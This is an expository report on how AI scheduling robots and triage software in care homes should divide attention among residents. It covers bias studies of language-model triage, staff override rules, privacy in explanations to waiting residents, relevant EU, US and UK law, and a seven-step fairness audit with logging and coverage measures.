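Less sensitive sensors miss more falls. Suppose a less sensitive setting cuts false alarms to 10 a week and detects 75% of falls. About 13% of alerts are then real, and checking all the alerts takes just under an hour a week. The home saves about two hours a week, but the sensors miss roughly 16 more falls a year. Managers should weigh this trade-off themselves, because they could easily accept a supplier's default setting without considering it.

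An AI assistant could also ask through a loudspeaker whether the resident is all right, and cancel the alert if she says yes. This would remove many false alarms for residents who can hear and speak, but deaf residents and those with aphasia would still need a visit each time. Someone who hates to be a nuisance might say she is fine while lying on the floor, so the assistant should cancel the alert only if a sensor also shows that she has got up.

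### When past neglect looks like low need

Developers could train software on a home's past calls or staff time instead of writing rules about need, but these records show what residents asked for or received, which may be much less than they needed. Suppose Peter and Vera each need 40 minutes of help a day with eating and drinking. Peter asks for help and gets 40 minutes, while Vera gets 20. Software trained on staff time will predict that Vera needs 20. If the home then schedules 20 minutes for her and retrains the software on the new records, the prediction will look perfectly accurate.

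Software could learn this kind of lesson from real records. If trained on the Trondheim time records, for example, it would predict that the most disabled residents need less time when their cognitive impairment is worse.

In the best-known case of this problem in health care, a widely used American algorithm that affected millions of patients treated the cost of their care as a measure of illness. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) recounts a study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), which found that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* attributes such errors to unequal access, since people who get less care also cost less. A care home's software could make the same mistake if it measured need by staff minutes, because residents whom staff neglect also receive less staff time.

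In *From Learning to Relearning*, a paper on robot navigation, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) imagine a hospital robot that learns from historical data how to plan its medicine rounds. If women have spent longer in emergency rooms, the robot could infer that they tolerate waiting, and so it could take longer to reach them. It could also bring men their medicine later because it has inferred that they have a higher pain threshold. They propose that the robot should log its own decisions, look for patterns linked to characteristics such as sex or race, and be penalized in training when it finds an unjustified one. They did not test this in a hospital. Someone would also need to list the characteristics to look for, and the list may not include how rarely a person calls for help.

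Copying past decisions can make software look better than it is. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the urgency levels that nurses gave to patients in an American emergency department. GPT-4o agreed with the nurses most closely when the researchers showed it 40 similar past cases, which raised its score from 0.56 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But Lee and colleagues note that the nurses' assessments were prone to mistakes, so some of the improvement could come from repeating those mistakes.

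The patient-selection software by Furian and colleagues learns from schedules that a computer worked out for simulated patients, so it doesn't imitate staff. But it still takes each patient's urgency grade as given. If nurses tended to grade quiet patients too low, the software's schedules would put patients in the wrong order, even if they were efficient.

### What nurses weigh

Another option is to ask nurses what they take into account and write it down. Iwamoto and colleagues did this with ten nurses on two wards of a Japanese university hospital, hoping to inform software that would show nurses their next task on a smartphone. They sorted the answers into nine categories under three themes:

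- **The patient's medical condition**, such as a sudden drop in blood pressure or oxygen.
- **Other care needs and wishes**, including dementia, fall risk, personality and preferences about the end of life.
- **The organisation of the work**, such as a doctor's timetable, the location of patients and the start of visiting hours.

Software can handle most of the first theme as numbers or categories, but the other two depend much more on context. One nurse goes early to patients with dementia because they may become anxious if she is late. Another tries not to keep patients waiting too long when they want to go shopping, because a long wait could damage their trust in her. A third answers every call bell immediately unless she has a compelling reason not to, which suits patients who can ring.

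Iwamoto and colleagues' study shows what a system would need to know but doesn't measure how much each factor should count, so a programmer would still have to decide how to weigh a patient's anxiety against a late wash. The four experienced nurses all worked in cardiology and the six novices in thoracic surgery, so the interviews can't separate the effects of experience from those of the ward.

Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that language models, programs that read and write text, could handle factors that don't fit into rules. Unlike a scheduling formula, a model could use a carer's note that Vera "isn't herself today". They also mention doubts about whether such models are reliable and can explain their decisions.

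### The same patient in different words

Several recent studies have tested language models by changing details that should not affect how urgently a patient needs care. Most used emergency or outpatient cases, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but a home would have to audit the one it planned to use, and could do so with the same method.

The way a patient describes a problem can affect a model's judgement of need more than the patient's gender does. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians to decide whether each patient in a set of cases could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The researchers then changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more colourful or more uncertain. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians'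 majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

Rewriting a case could accidentally change its medical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Across all the rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, which on a ward would put people who could wait in the urgent part of the queue.

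Models may recognise that someone is exaggerating or playing down symptoms and still misjudge the urgency. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, minimised them or insisted on their own diagnosis. As the conversation went on, the best of seven models came to give the correct style a probability of about 80%, but the models' errors about urgency barely changed. Several models did better when the researchers included the model's own guess about the style in the question. A home could try something similar by telling the system that a particular resident usually understates her pain.

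A robot may also give too much weight to the first thing a resident says. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and found that information after the initial complaint did not improve their triage. A robot with this flaw could harm a resident who first says she is only a little tired and mentions chest pain later.

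The largest test that changed patients' gender found that gender can affect the urgency level a model assigns, though randomness affects it too. Young and Matthews used 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models assigned each case one of five urgency levels. The researchers also ran the test with name, age and gender removed, which should make the two cases in each pair identical. In the last column, a figure above 1 means that the model rated the woman as less urgent more often than it rated the man as less urgent.

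| Model | Pairs with different answers | The same, with name, age and gender removed | Women rated lower for each man rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Nearly all of Gemini's differences disappeared without the identifying details, so gender and name probably caused them. Nemotron gave different answers to most pairs even without those details, which suggests that it was largely inconsistent. Such inconsistency is also unfair, since a resident's place in the queue would depend on luck. DeepSeek was inconsistent too, but its errors went against women about twice as often as against men. For chest pain, it rated the woman lower in 91 pairs and the man lower in 10.

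Gemini's bias was stronger among older patients. Among patients over 65, it rated women lower about twice as often as men, but among those under 45, it rated women lower slightly less often than men. This matters in care homes, where most residents are women. These figures are counts of disagreements between answers, and Young and Matthews did not show that any patient would have come to harm.

Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably help. When Young and Matthews told the models to ignore demographic details, Gemini's ratings became more balanced between women and men. But the share of pairs with different answers rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Removing age, name and gender worked very well for Gemini, but a care home could hardly hide a resident's age or identity from a robot that can recognize her.

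Bias can also move people up the queue. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social details. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. High-income patients were more likely to get advanced scans. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each patient by combining two sexes with six racial groups. They found that differences between the sexes were larger in some racial groups than in others.

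The few tests closer to nursing are more about what care patients get than who gets it first. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 care plans for a heart patient who became upset after a nurse failed to insert a drip. Plans for older patients were 33% more likely to include pain management than plans for young ones, and 62% more likely to include family support. Plans for patients on low incomes were 10% less likely to suggest changes to their surroundings. Some extra help for older people may be sensible, but it's hard to see why poorer patients should get less help with their surroundings. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

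These tests all gave the model a written account of the patient. Vera can't provide one, so a carer would have to write it for her. If the carer writes "no complaints", the model may put Vera last even if it has no bias against women, old people or people who have had a stroke.

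## Who may change the order, and what are waiting residents told?

If the software ranks Vera last because a carer wrote "no complaints", someone has to be able to move her up. Several groups could claim that power, or the power to set the ranking rules in the first place. Researchers do not appear to have compared ways of dividing this authority, so the table proposes a division based on argument.

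| Who | Why they have a claim | Before the robot starts work | During a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | They live with the result | Help to write the rule | Ask, refuse, or give up a turn |
| Nurses | They can judge clinical risk | Define emergencies | Move anyone up or down for a clinical reason |
| Care workers | They know residents' habits and see them that day | Try the rule out on ordinary shifts | Send the robot to an urgent task, or hold it back |
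| Managers | They answer for the home | Approve the rule and the guaranteed minimum | Settle disputes between staff |
| Families | They know the resident's history and may speak for her | Comment on the rule and supply information | Report a need, as any visitor can |
| Payers | They fund the care | Set the standard they will pay for | Nothing |
| Manufacturer | It knows what the machine can do safely | Disclose the default settings | Stop an unsafe robot |

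Some payers will want more than the table gives them. Suppose 12 residents share six hours of robot time a day, 30 minutes each, and three families each pay for an extra half hour. The other nine residents then drop from 30 minutes to 20. The home could sell extra time if the money pays for a second robot or a longer working day for the first, because then nobody loses time.

The manufacturer must be able to stop an unsafe robot, but it shouldn't be able to change whose turn comes first. A software update that changes how the program breaks ties could move a resident from first to last without anyone at the home noticing. The contract should require the manufacturer to announce such changes and wait for the manager's approval.

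### Before the first shift, and during it

Before the robot starts work, the home should settle which events count as emergencies, how large the guaranteed minimum is, how fast a waiting request gains priority, who can override the order, and what the robot tells people who wait. One advantage of deciding early is that nobody yet knows who will need help at a given time. But staff do know which residents ring most and whose relatives write to complain, and a manager could still design the rule around them, which is a reason to include residents and an outsider in the discussion.

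During a shift, staff should decide only about particular people at particular moments, such as whether Peter can wait five minutes today. But when a resident is dying, or a stomach bug keeps everyone on a corridor in their rooms, the nurse in charge may want different priorities for several days. She should be able to set them with an end date, because otherwise people will forget to change them back.

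Caregivers at one American senior living community described a similar division. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, observed staff at work and interviewed five of them about a possible care robot. Four wanted it to follow a hierarchy. One caregiver said a nurse manager would need to program the priorities, but caregivers should be able to step in. In her example, six residents call at once when someone has just fallen. The caregiver sends the robot to room 307, where a resident should have gone to bed 20 minutes earlier, to check that she is safe or tell her that the caregiver is running late.

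Stegner and Mutlu turned this into a design scenario in which a caregiver gives the robot an urgent task and it interrupts its schedule. No robot worked in the building, and none of the interviewees had experience with one outside films and other media. The study therefore shows what a few caregivers wanted, not whether such interruptions would help. Stegner and Mutlu also ask whether the robot should "belong" to one caregiver at a time. This would prevent contradictory orders, but other caregivers' residents would depend on that caregiver's willingness to share the robot.

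Residents have less authority in this design. The summary guideline has the robot check residents' requests with caregivers before acting on them. The fuller discussion limits this to requests that don't fit a resident's prescribed care, such as a diabetic's request for sweets. The narrower version is better. If Joan wants the robot to open the curtains, she shouldn't have to wait for a busy carer to approve it.

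### Should any carer be able to overrule the robot?

Carers know things that the robot doesn't. One of Stegner and Mutlu's interviewees explained that residents' medical records don't mention which blankets they like or in what order. Another knew of cognitively impaired residents who never use the call light and so need checking. A carer who sees that Vera looks unwell can't wait for a manager to approve a change. If the software stopped the carer from sending help, it would be unfair to blame the carer for what happened next.

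Letting staff override the order freely also has a drawback, because they can go back to serving complainers first, which a written rule was partly meant to prevent. For example, a son might ask a carer why the robot hasn't visited his mother. The carer has four other things to do and can send the robot with one tap, but she may not know whose visit that cancels.

Small exceptions also add up. If six carers each send the robot on two ten-minute errands during an eight-hour shift, the errands take two hours, a quarter of its working time. Even if every errand is reasonable, that time will tend to come from residents who don't ask about late visits, because carers will soon override the order for those who do.

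Requiring a manager's permission would prevent this but would be dangerous at night, when there may be no manager in the building. A better compromise is to let any carer on duty redirect the robot at once, under four conditions:

- The screen shows who will wait as a result, and for roughly how long.
- The carer picks a reason from a short list or says it aloud, afterwards if her hands are full.
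- The resident who loses her visit keeps her claim to it.
- Only a manager can cancel a visit that a resident needs to reach her guaranteed minimum, except in an emergency.

The first condition probably matters most. A carer who would readily choose "send the robot to Mrs Hill" may think again if the option reads "send the robot to Mrs Hill and end Joan's first conversation this week". The home would also have a record of overrides to analyse later. However, some carers may avoid justified overrides because they don't want them recorded, especially if managers have used other records to discipline people. Managers could promise not to judge performance by the number of overrides, but this would only help if staff believed them.

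Two carers can also give the robot conflicting orders. *Considerations for End-User Development in the Caregiving Domain* (Stegner, Porfirio and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional example in which a robot is refilling residents' water when a resident falls elsewhere. A caregiver who was about to help another resident shower has to respond to the fall, so she tells the robot to let the waiting resident know. In the story, one caregiver gives the robot both tasks, though the paper's discussion treats them as coming from two caregivers.

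Stegner and colleagues reject first come, first served here, because the message would arrive after the water round and probably after the resident had become agitated. They suggest scheduling software that drops or only partly completes some tasks when there are too many to finish, and a separate screen where people resolve the remaining conflicts. In this example the robot can simply deliver the message first, since that takes a minute and most people can wait a minute for water. It should then resume the round where it stopped, or the residents at the end will wait longest again. If two carers both call their tasks urgent, the robot should tell each carer about the other's task, because they can settle the conflict between them faster than any formula could.

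### "Who fell?"

The resident waiting for her shower asks the robot who had the accident. The robot may have this information, but Stegner and colleagues say it must not tell her, partly because HIPAA, the American health privacy law, restricts sharing personal health information. They propose that caregivers see every detail of the robot's tasks, while residents see an anonymised schedule and can change only tasks that involve them.

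Leaving out names does little to protect privacy in a small home. If 11 of the 12 residents are in the lounge, a schedule that shows "urgent: resident fall" identifies the twelfth. Residents can also guess from ambulances and closed doors. The home can't prevent this, but the robot shouldn't confirm their guesses.

The waiting resident still deserves an explanation. Caregivers told Stegner and Mutlu that residents can be upset when staff are even five minutes late. If she hears only "there is a delay", she can't tell whether someone is in danger or the home has forgotten her. The robot could say:

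> "Maria has been called to something urgent, so your shower will be delayed, probably until half past three. I'll tell you if that changes."

This gives her a reason, a new time and a promise of an update, but doesn't reveal who needed Maria or what happened. If she asks who it was, the robot could add, "I don't talk to residents about each other's care, and I won't talk to anyone about yours."

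The robot has to use the second answer consistently. If it says no when she asks, "Is it Peter?" but refuses to answer when she asks about Ruth, she will know that it's Ruth. The robot should therefore refuse to confirm or deny any name, even on quiet days. The first sentence must also be true. If Maria is on her break or dealing with an angry relative, the robot should say that she is delayed, because residents who catch it inventing emergencies will stop believing the real ones. The time it gives should come from Maria or from a prediction that is usually right.

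The robot should adapt the sentence for some residents. A resident with dementia may need to hear only that Maria is coming later, and to hear it again in ten minutes. A deaf resident needs it on a screen, turned so that visitors can't read about her shower. Vera can't ask why nobody has come, so the robot should tell her without being asked. Friends may also want to know about each other, and a resident could agree in advance that, if she falls, the home may tell a particular friend.

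Protecting privacy makes it harder for the waiting resident to judge whether the home treated her fairly. "Something urgent" could cover a broken hip or a relative who shouted. Someone with access to the records, such as a manager or an independent advocate, can check which it was and could tell her, without naming anybody, whether the delay followed the home's rule.

### When the robot favours someone else

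Experiments give some idea of how people react when a robot helps somebody else more, though none involved residents. Claure and colleagues used a laboratory game to study how views of fairness change. In it, 40 people, aged about 27 on average, competed against a robot called Shutter to shoot alien spaceships, while a second robot, a Nao, helped by shooting spaceships for one side or the other. In one two-minute round, the Nao divided its help equally. In two others, it helped only one player for either the first or the second minute and divided its help equally in the other. It favoured half the participants and favoured Shutter over the other half. Participants then watched a video of each round and rated the Nao's fairness from 1 to 5 at three points.

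When the unequal minute came first, the average rating fell from 2.88 at the start to 1.92 halfway through, and recovered only to 2.22 by the end. When it came second, the rating fell from 3.28 halfway through to 1.82 at the end. Participants rated the whole round about the same after early unfairness (1.60) and late unfairness (1.63), compared with 3.48 when help was equal. The researchers had expected late unfairness to damage people's overall opinion more, because they would remember it better. Ratings of the robot's moral trustworthiness were also more than a third lower after either kind of unequal round.

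The experiment didn't test whether a robot can make up for withholding help. The Nao only went back to equal shares afterwards, so Joan might still forgive a short visit today if she got a longer one tomorrow. The two players also needed help equally, and residents may accept unequal treatment more easily when they know that the robot left for something urgent.

The players' explanations are more useful for deciding what a robot should say. The Nao's period of favouritism followed a timetable that the participants weren't told about. When asked what had guided its choices, those who had lost out mentioned bias in 23% of responses, compared with 11% for those who had benefited. One favoured player thought it had considered who was winning. The study didn't test whether an explanation from the robot would have changed these views, but it suggests that people who aren't given a reason will come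 up with their own, and that those who lose out will often suspect favouritism.

Unequal help can also cause trouble between people. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* reports that when groups built towers or played Tetris together in experiments, unfair allocation by a machine could create tension among teammates and affect their performance. Those were short tasks with a shared goal. Residents aren't working as a team, but they eat at the same table for years. If the robot leaves Joan to help Peter every afternoon, she may resent him more than the robot.

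### A fair procedure when people disagree

Some people will disagree with even a well-explained rule, as a carer might who thinks Ruth's cardigan should come before Joan's conversation. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin addressed such disagreement in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), a paper about how American insurers decide which treatments to cover. They argued that people who can't agree on principles may still accept a decision as legitimate if those who make it follow a fair procedure. They called this approach accountability for reasonableness and set four conditions for it.

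**Publicity** means that the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone affected. A home could put its priority rule on one page, in large print, and explain it to people before they move in. The page should include the unpopular parts, such as the fact that the robot will usually interrupt a chat to fetch a drink. The home can publish the rule without publishing anybody's health information.

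**Relevance** means that decision makers rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources. "She is in pain" passes, and "her son might write to the regulator" fails. "It saves the robot's battery" is harder to classify. It may pass if the saved time goes to residents, but the home would have to defend it to a resident who waits longer because her room is at the end of the corridor.

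**Revision and appeals** means people can challenge decisions, and the home changes its rule when somebody produces new evidence or a better argument. During a shift, a resident could ask a carer to reconsider. Afterwards, she could complain about a pattern, such as the robot cutting short her last six visits. The home can't give back the lost time, but it could protect her next visit or raise everyone's minimum.

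**Enforcement** means that somebody makes sure the home meets the other three conditions. If the manager writes the rule, hears the appeals and decides whether the process was fair, residents have little protection. A residents' council and a person from outside the home could share this work.

The appeals condition is risky in a care home because the residents most likely to appeal are those who already complain successfully or have relatives to do it for them. A home that responds generously to appeals could shift robot time away from Vera through a procedure that looks fair. Gibson, Martin and Singer noticed a related problem with unequal power in hospitals, and in 2005 they proposed a fifth condition, empowerment, under which institutions should reduce differences in power and help people take part. For Vera, this might mean an advocate who appeals on her behalf and a monthly review of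 a few randomly chosen residents who have not complained.

The procedure doesn't tell anyone what to decide, so two homes could satisfy all the conditions and give opposite answers about Joan and Ruth. That seems tolerable if people can find out a home's answer before choosing the home, though many move in after a hospital stay, when they have little choice.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk in Annex III. An AI assistant that ranks alerts about falls and chest pain might fall into this category, but a robot choosing between chatting with one resident and fetching another's cardigan does not. The classification depends largely on the supplier's stated purpose, and a home that turns an ordinary scheduling tool into a triage tool may take on the supplier's legal duties.

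Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night carer who can see that a ranking is bad but isn't allowed to change it would lack that authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, so it probably doesn't cover a ten-minute wait for company.

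The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for Annex III uses until December 2027 at the latest, so a home should check the current text for the date that applies.

The main American rule is a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (45 CFR 92.210). It prohibits health providers that receive federal funding from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

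Nearly every useful measure of need in a nursing home, such as mobility or memory, also measures disability. The regulation doesn't ban such inputs, and a home could hardly protect Vera without them. But a rule that ranks residents by benefit per minute could be hard to defend, because it puts Vera last for being slow to drink after her stroke. The regulation covers tools that support clinical decisions, so it is more likely to apply to software that ranks alerts for a nurse than to a robot choosing whom to entertain. It may not apply to a privately funded assisted living facility.

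In November 2026, England had new guidance on AI in social care but no AI law specific to care homes. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care on 20 November, is non-statutory and aimed mainly at local authorities, though its principles extend to other social care providers. It covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). In the announcement, Isabelle Trowler, a chief social worker, says that professional judgement should stay central and that organisations must take responsibility for governing AI. The examples given there are mostly administrative, such as transcribing notes, and none involves choosing which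 resident waits.

*Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care's September guidance for care providers, requires a member of care staff to review any care plan that AI helped to write. The review gives staff a chance to notice if Vera's drinks are missing from the plan. Scotland has separate guidance, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace sent to health boards and local authorities in August.

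Existing law applies to care robots. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care in England, published its first formal statement on AI in May 2026. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* mentions sensors that identify people at risk of falling among the technologies already in use. In a commentary, VODG, an association of disability charities, took the regulator's message to be that existing regulation already covers AI. The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and a home whose robot responds only to spoken requests may struggle to show that it made any for Vera.

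## How can the division of attention be audited?

To find out whether Vera gets her fair share of the robot's attention, a home needs to know what the robot did for her and what she needed. The robot can record what it did, but somebody has to go and check what she needed, because she can't ask for it.

Researchers do not appear to have audited how a care robot divides its attention among residents. But several teams tested ways of auditing clinical software in 2025 and 2026, mostly for emergency departments, and older studies examined hospital queues and nursing home call lights. A home could combine their methods in seven steps:

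1. Write down the rule the robot should follow and what would count as a failure.
2. Measure care in the home before the robot arrives.
3. Log every claim on the robot's attention, including those it refuses and those nobody voices.
4. Compare what different residents received.
5. Replay recorded cases with one detail changed.
6. Examine the overrides.
7. Correct the faults and repeat the audit.

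Some of the steps have been tried in hospitals, but the case for putting them together in a care home rests on argument.

### Before the robot arrives

An auditor needs numerical targets as well as the home's published priority rule. For example, the home might promise that when residents need the toilet, a carer will reach nine in ten of them within ten minutes, and that every resident will get a 30-minute visit each week. Managers should set these targets before they see any results, because almost any result can look acceptable if the target is chosen afterwards.

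Young and Matthews set thresholds for five fairness measures before auditing language models. They later replaced one criterion because two pilot models already met it, which left no room to show an improvement, and they reported the change. If a care home finds that one of its thresholds is useless, the home can change it, as long as it records when and why.

The home then needs a baseline from before the robot starts. A staff questionnaire such as BERNCA-NH can show which tasks staff leave undone, but the home also needs waiting times and minutes of care for each resident. Four weeks seems a sensible minimum, since it includes weekends and some staff absences. *Beyond ratios*, a simulation of nurse staffing in English hospitals, similarly set each ward's basic staffing from a 20-day sample of patients' needs. If the robot starts on one corridor, the other can serve as a comparison. Without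 one, the home might mistake the effects of winter flu or good new carers for effects of the robot.

### Call lights that nobody cancelled

The records from a home's existing call system can be badly wrong, so they may not be a reliable baseline. Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, used a stopwatch to time 201 calls at a 300-bed home in New York State, from the call until a staff member entered the room. The average was 9 minutes, and about half the responses took longer than the home's five-minute standard. They chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, so 9 minutes may not be typical.

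In one of the home's two units, staff had muted the alarm at the nurses' station, and nursing assistants forgot to cancel over 16% of calls after responding. The light stayed on, so a colleague might answer the same call again.

Call lights that staff forget to cancel also distort the records. *The contribution of staff call light response time to fall* (Tzeng, Titler and colleagues, 2012) used logs from four American hospitals that measured response time from the call to its cancellation. Suppose staff reach 100 residents after an average of 9 minutes but leave 16 of the call lights on for another half hour. Such a log would show an average response time of 13.8 minutes.

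Other habits make staff look faster in the log than they are. In about 10% of the calls that Ali and Li observed, staff cancelled the light but asked the resident to wait while they finished helping someone else, so the log would show a prompt response while the resident was still waiting. In around 3%, they forgot to come back. Broken equipment also caused problems. In 15 cases staff learned of the call directly from the resident, and some residents went to the door and shouted.

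An observer should time a sample of calls, perhaps a hundred, before the home relies on its call log. The robot's own log needs the same check, especially if the software closes a request as soon as it has alerted a carer.

### What to log

The nearest thing to a standard for robot records is a draft in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). It describes a recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, that stores what the robot sensed, decided and did. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

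The draft is meant mainly for investigating accidents and near misses, and an audit of fairness needs different data. The field for the robot's decision and its reason is optional, as are nearly all the other operational fields. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. That may be fine for investigating a recent accident, but an auditor checking whether a resident has missed visits over several months needs records for the whole period.

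An entry in a care home's log should contain at least the following:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Resident | A code in place of the name |
| Source of the claim | Request, schedule, sensor, member of staff or independent nurse |
| Start | When the need arose or fell due, if known, and when the system registered it |
| Need and urgency | What the resident needed, how urgent the software thought it was, and on what evidence |
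| Competing claims | Who else was waiting and the order the software chose |
| Rule | The software version and the reason for the order |
| Outcome | Helped, passed to staff, postponed, refused or abandoned |
| Help | When it started and ended, and whether a robot or a person gave it |
| Override | Who changed the order, why, and who waited longer as a result |
| Confirmation | Whether the need was met, and who checked |

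The log should record refused requests in full, because a log of only completed tasks will make any robot look successful. It should also open an entry when a scheduled need falls due. If nobody brings Vera's three o'clock drink, the log will show an open claim at four, even though she never called.

### Waits and missed visits

The first measure is waiting time, from when a need arises to when help starts. The home should report the median and 90th-percentile waits separately for each class of urgency. If the classes were combined, quick magazine deliveries could hide slow responses to people who need the toilet. *Homelessness and Emergency Department Use* (Weerasinghe and Campbell, 2023) likewise compared waits across levels of urgency in a Canadian hospital.

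If nobody meets a request, there is no time at which help began, so software may leave the request out. Suppose four residents wait 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes for help to the toilet and nobody reaches a fifth. The average for the four is 7 minutes, but it would have been 17.6 minutes if a carer had reached the fifth after an hour. Counting the unmet request as the longest wait gives a median of 8 minutes. The home should also report how many requests went unmet.

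An audit should list the longest waits separately, with the circumstances of each. Tzeng and colleagues studied monthly average response times to call lights on 28 hospital wards. Half of these averages were 193 seconds or less, but the slowest tenth were over 12 minutes. They also found fewer falls where staff responded faster and where patients used their call lights more. The link with call-light use is a reason not to treat a drop in calls as a success, though it doesn't prove that calling prevents falls.

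For the guaranteed minimum, the breach rate is

breaches = (weeks in which a resident fell short of the minimum, added up over all residents) / (residents × weeks)

The breach rate can hide one person's neglect. In a home with 40 residents, an audit of 13 weeks covers 520 resident-weeks. If Joan gets no visit in six of those weeks and everyone else is visited every week, the breach rate is only 1.2%. The home should therefore also report the highest number of breaches for any one resident and the longest run of weeks any resident went without a visit.

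### Minutes received and minutes needed

None of these measures shows whether residents get enough of the robot's time for what they need. For that, the home can calculate coverage:

coverage = minutes received / minutes of assessed need

In a hypothetical home, 10 residents cannot call for help and 30 can. A nurse has assessed how many minutes a day the robot could usefully spend with each of the 40 residents.

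| Daily average per resident | Cannot call | Can call |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes received | 9 | 15 |
| Minutes of assessed need | 30 | 20 |
| Coverage | 30% | 75% |
| Wait after a call | No calls to measure | 6 minutes |

Residents who cannot call get 60% as many raw minutes as the others, but only 40% as much coverage. The average wait after a call excludes them, so the home could truthfully advertise an average response time of six minutes while Vera's group went without most of the help it needed.

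Giving everyone equal minutes would not close the gap. Each resident would get 13.5 of the robot's 540 working minutes a day. Coverage would then be 45% for residents who cannot call and about 68% for the rest. Equal coverage of 60% would require 18 minutes for each resident who cannot call and 12 for each of the others. A home may have reasons to divide the time differently, but it should know how it is dividing it.

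Coverage can be misleading if it combines different kinds of help. Suppose Vera needs 10 minutes of help with drinking and 20 minutes of company, and the robot gives her 30 minutes of company and no help with drinking. Her total coverage is 100%. The home should calculate coverage separately for each kind of need and not count minutes beyond the assessed amount.

The nurse also mustn't base her assessment on the minutes Vera already gets, or coverage will be 100% however thirsty Vera is.

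### Finding needs that nobody voiced

A nurse who doesn't work for the home can estimate how much the log misses. She visits randomly chosen residents at random times, without seeing the robot's ranking, and checks whether they need anything. If a resident does, she must meet the need or call someone at once. She then checks the log to see whether the system already had an open claim for that need. Her help changes the care slightly, but it would be wrong to leave someone thirsty for the sake of the data.

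Suppose a nurse makes 200 visits over four weeks, half of them to residents who cannot call. She finds 15 needs among the residents who can call, 12 of them already in the log, and 35 among those who can't, only 7 of them in the log. The log therefore included 80% of the needs she found in the first group and 20% of those in the second. At five minutes each, the visits take her about 17 hours.

Studies of records alone have a similar weakness. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) used a language model to look for bias in hospitals' triage records. It warns that conclusions about bedside care would first require a reassessment of patients by clinicians who don't know the original decision, a review of patients' charts, or a check against patients' outcomes.

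### Where staff time goes

The robot may also change how much time staff spend with each resident. If carers know that the robot visits Joan every afternoon, they may stop looking in on her. The robot's log would then show her getting more attention, even though fewer people were visiting her.

A Finnish trial shows how large such a change could be. Kajander-Unkuri, Vaismoradi and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals' use*, studied 64 home care clients who received a tabletop robot that dispenses medicine and gives spoken reminders. Beforehand, staff made 878 medication visits to these clients over five weekdays, nearly 14 each. Two months after the robots arrived, staff made 66, about one each. Visits to 46 comparison clients fell only from 670 to 668.

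The trial counted only visits that involved medication, so it doesn't show whether staff came for other reasons or who received the time they saved. Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues note that medication is the only reason for a visit for many older clients, and that using a robot could increase loneliness. Staff did not offer the robot to people with memory disorders. Those people might have benefited from the freed time, but nobody measured whether they did.

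Evidence from Japan is more encouraging but cannot show what individual residents gained or lost. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that homes with robots used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers, and that their care workers moved towards "human touch" tasks. According to Stanford University, all the growth in employment was among staff on flexible, often part-time contracts. That could be a drawback for Vera, who depends on carers who know her, although the same research suggests that continuity of care may improve.

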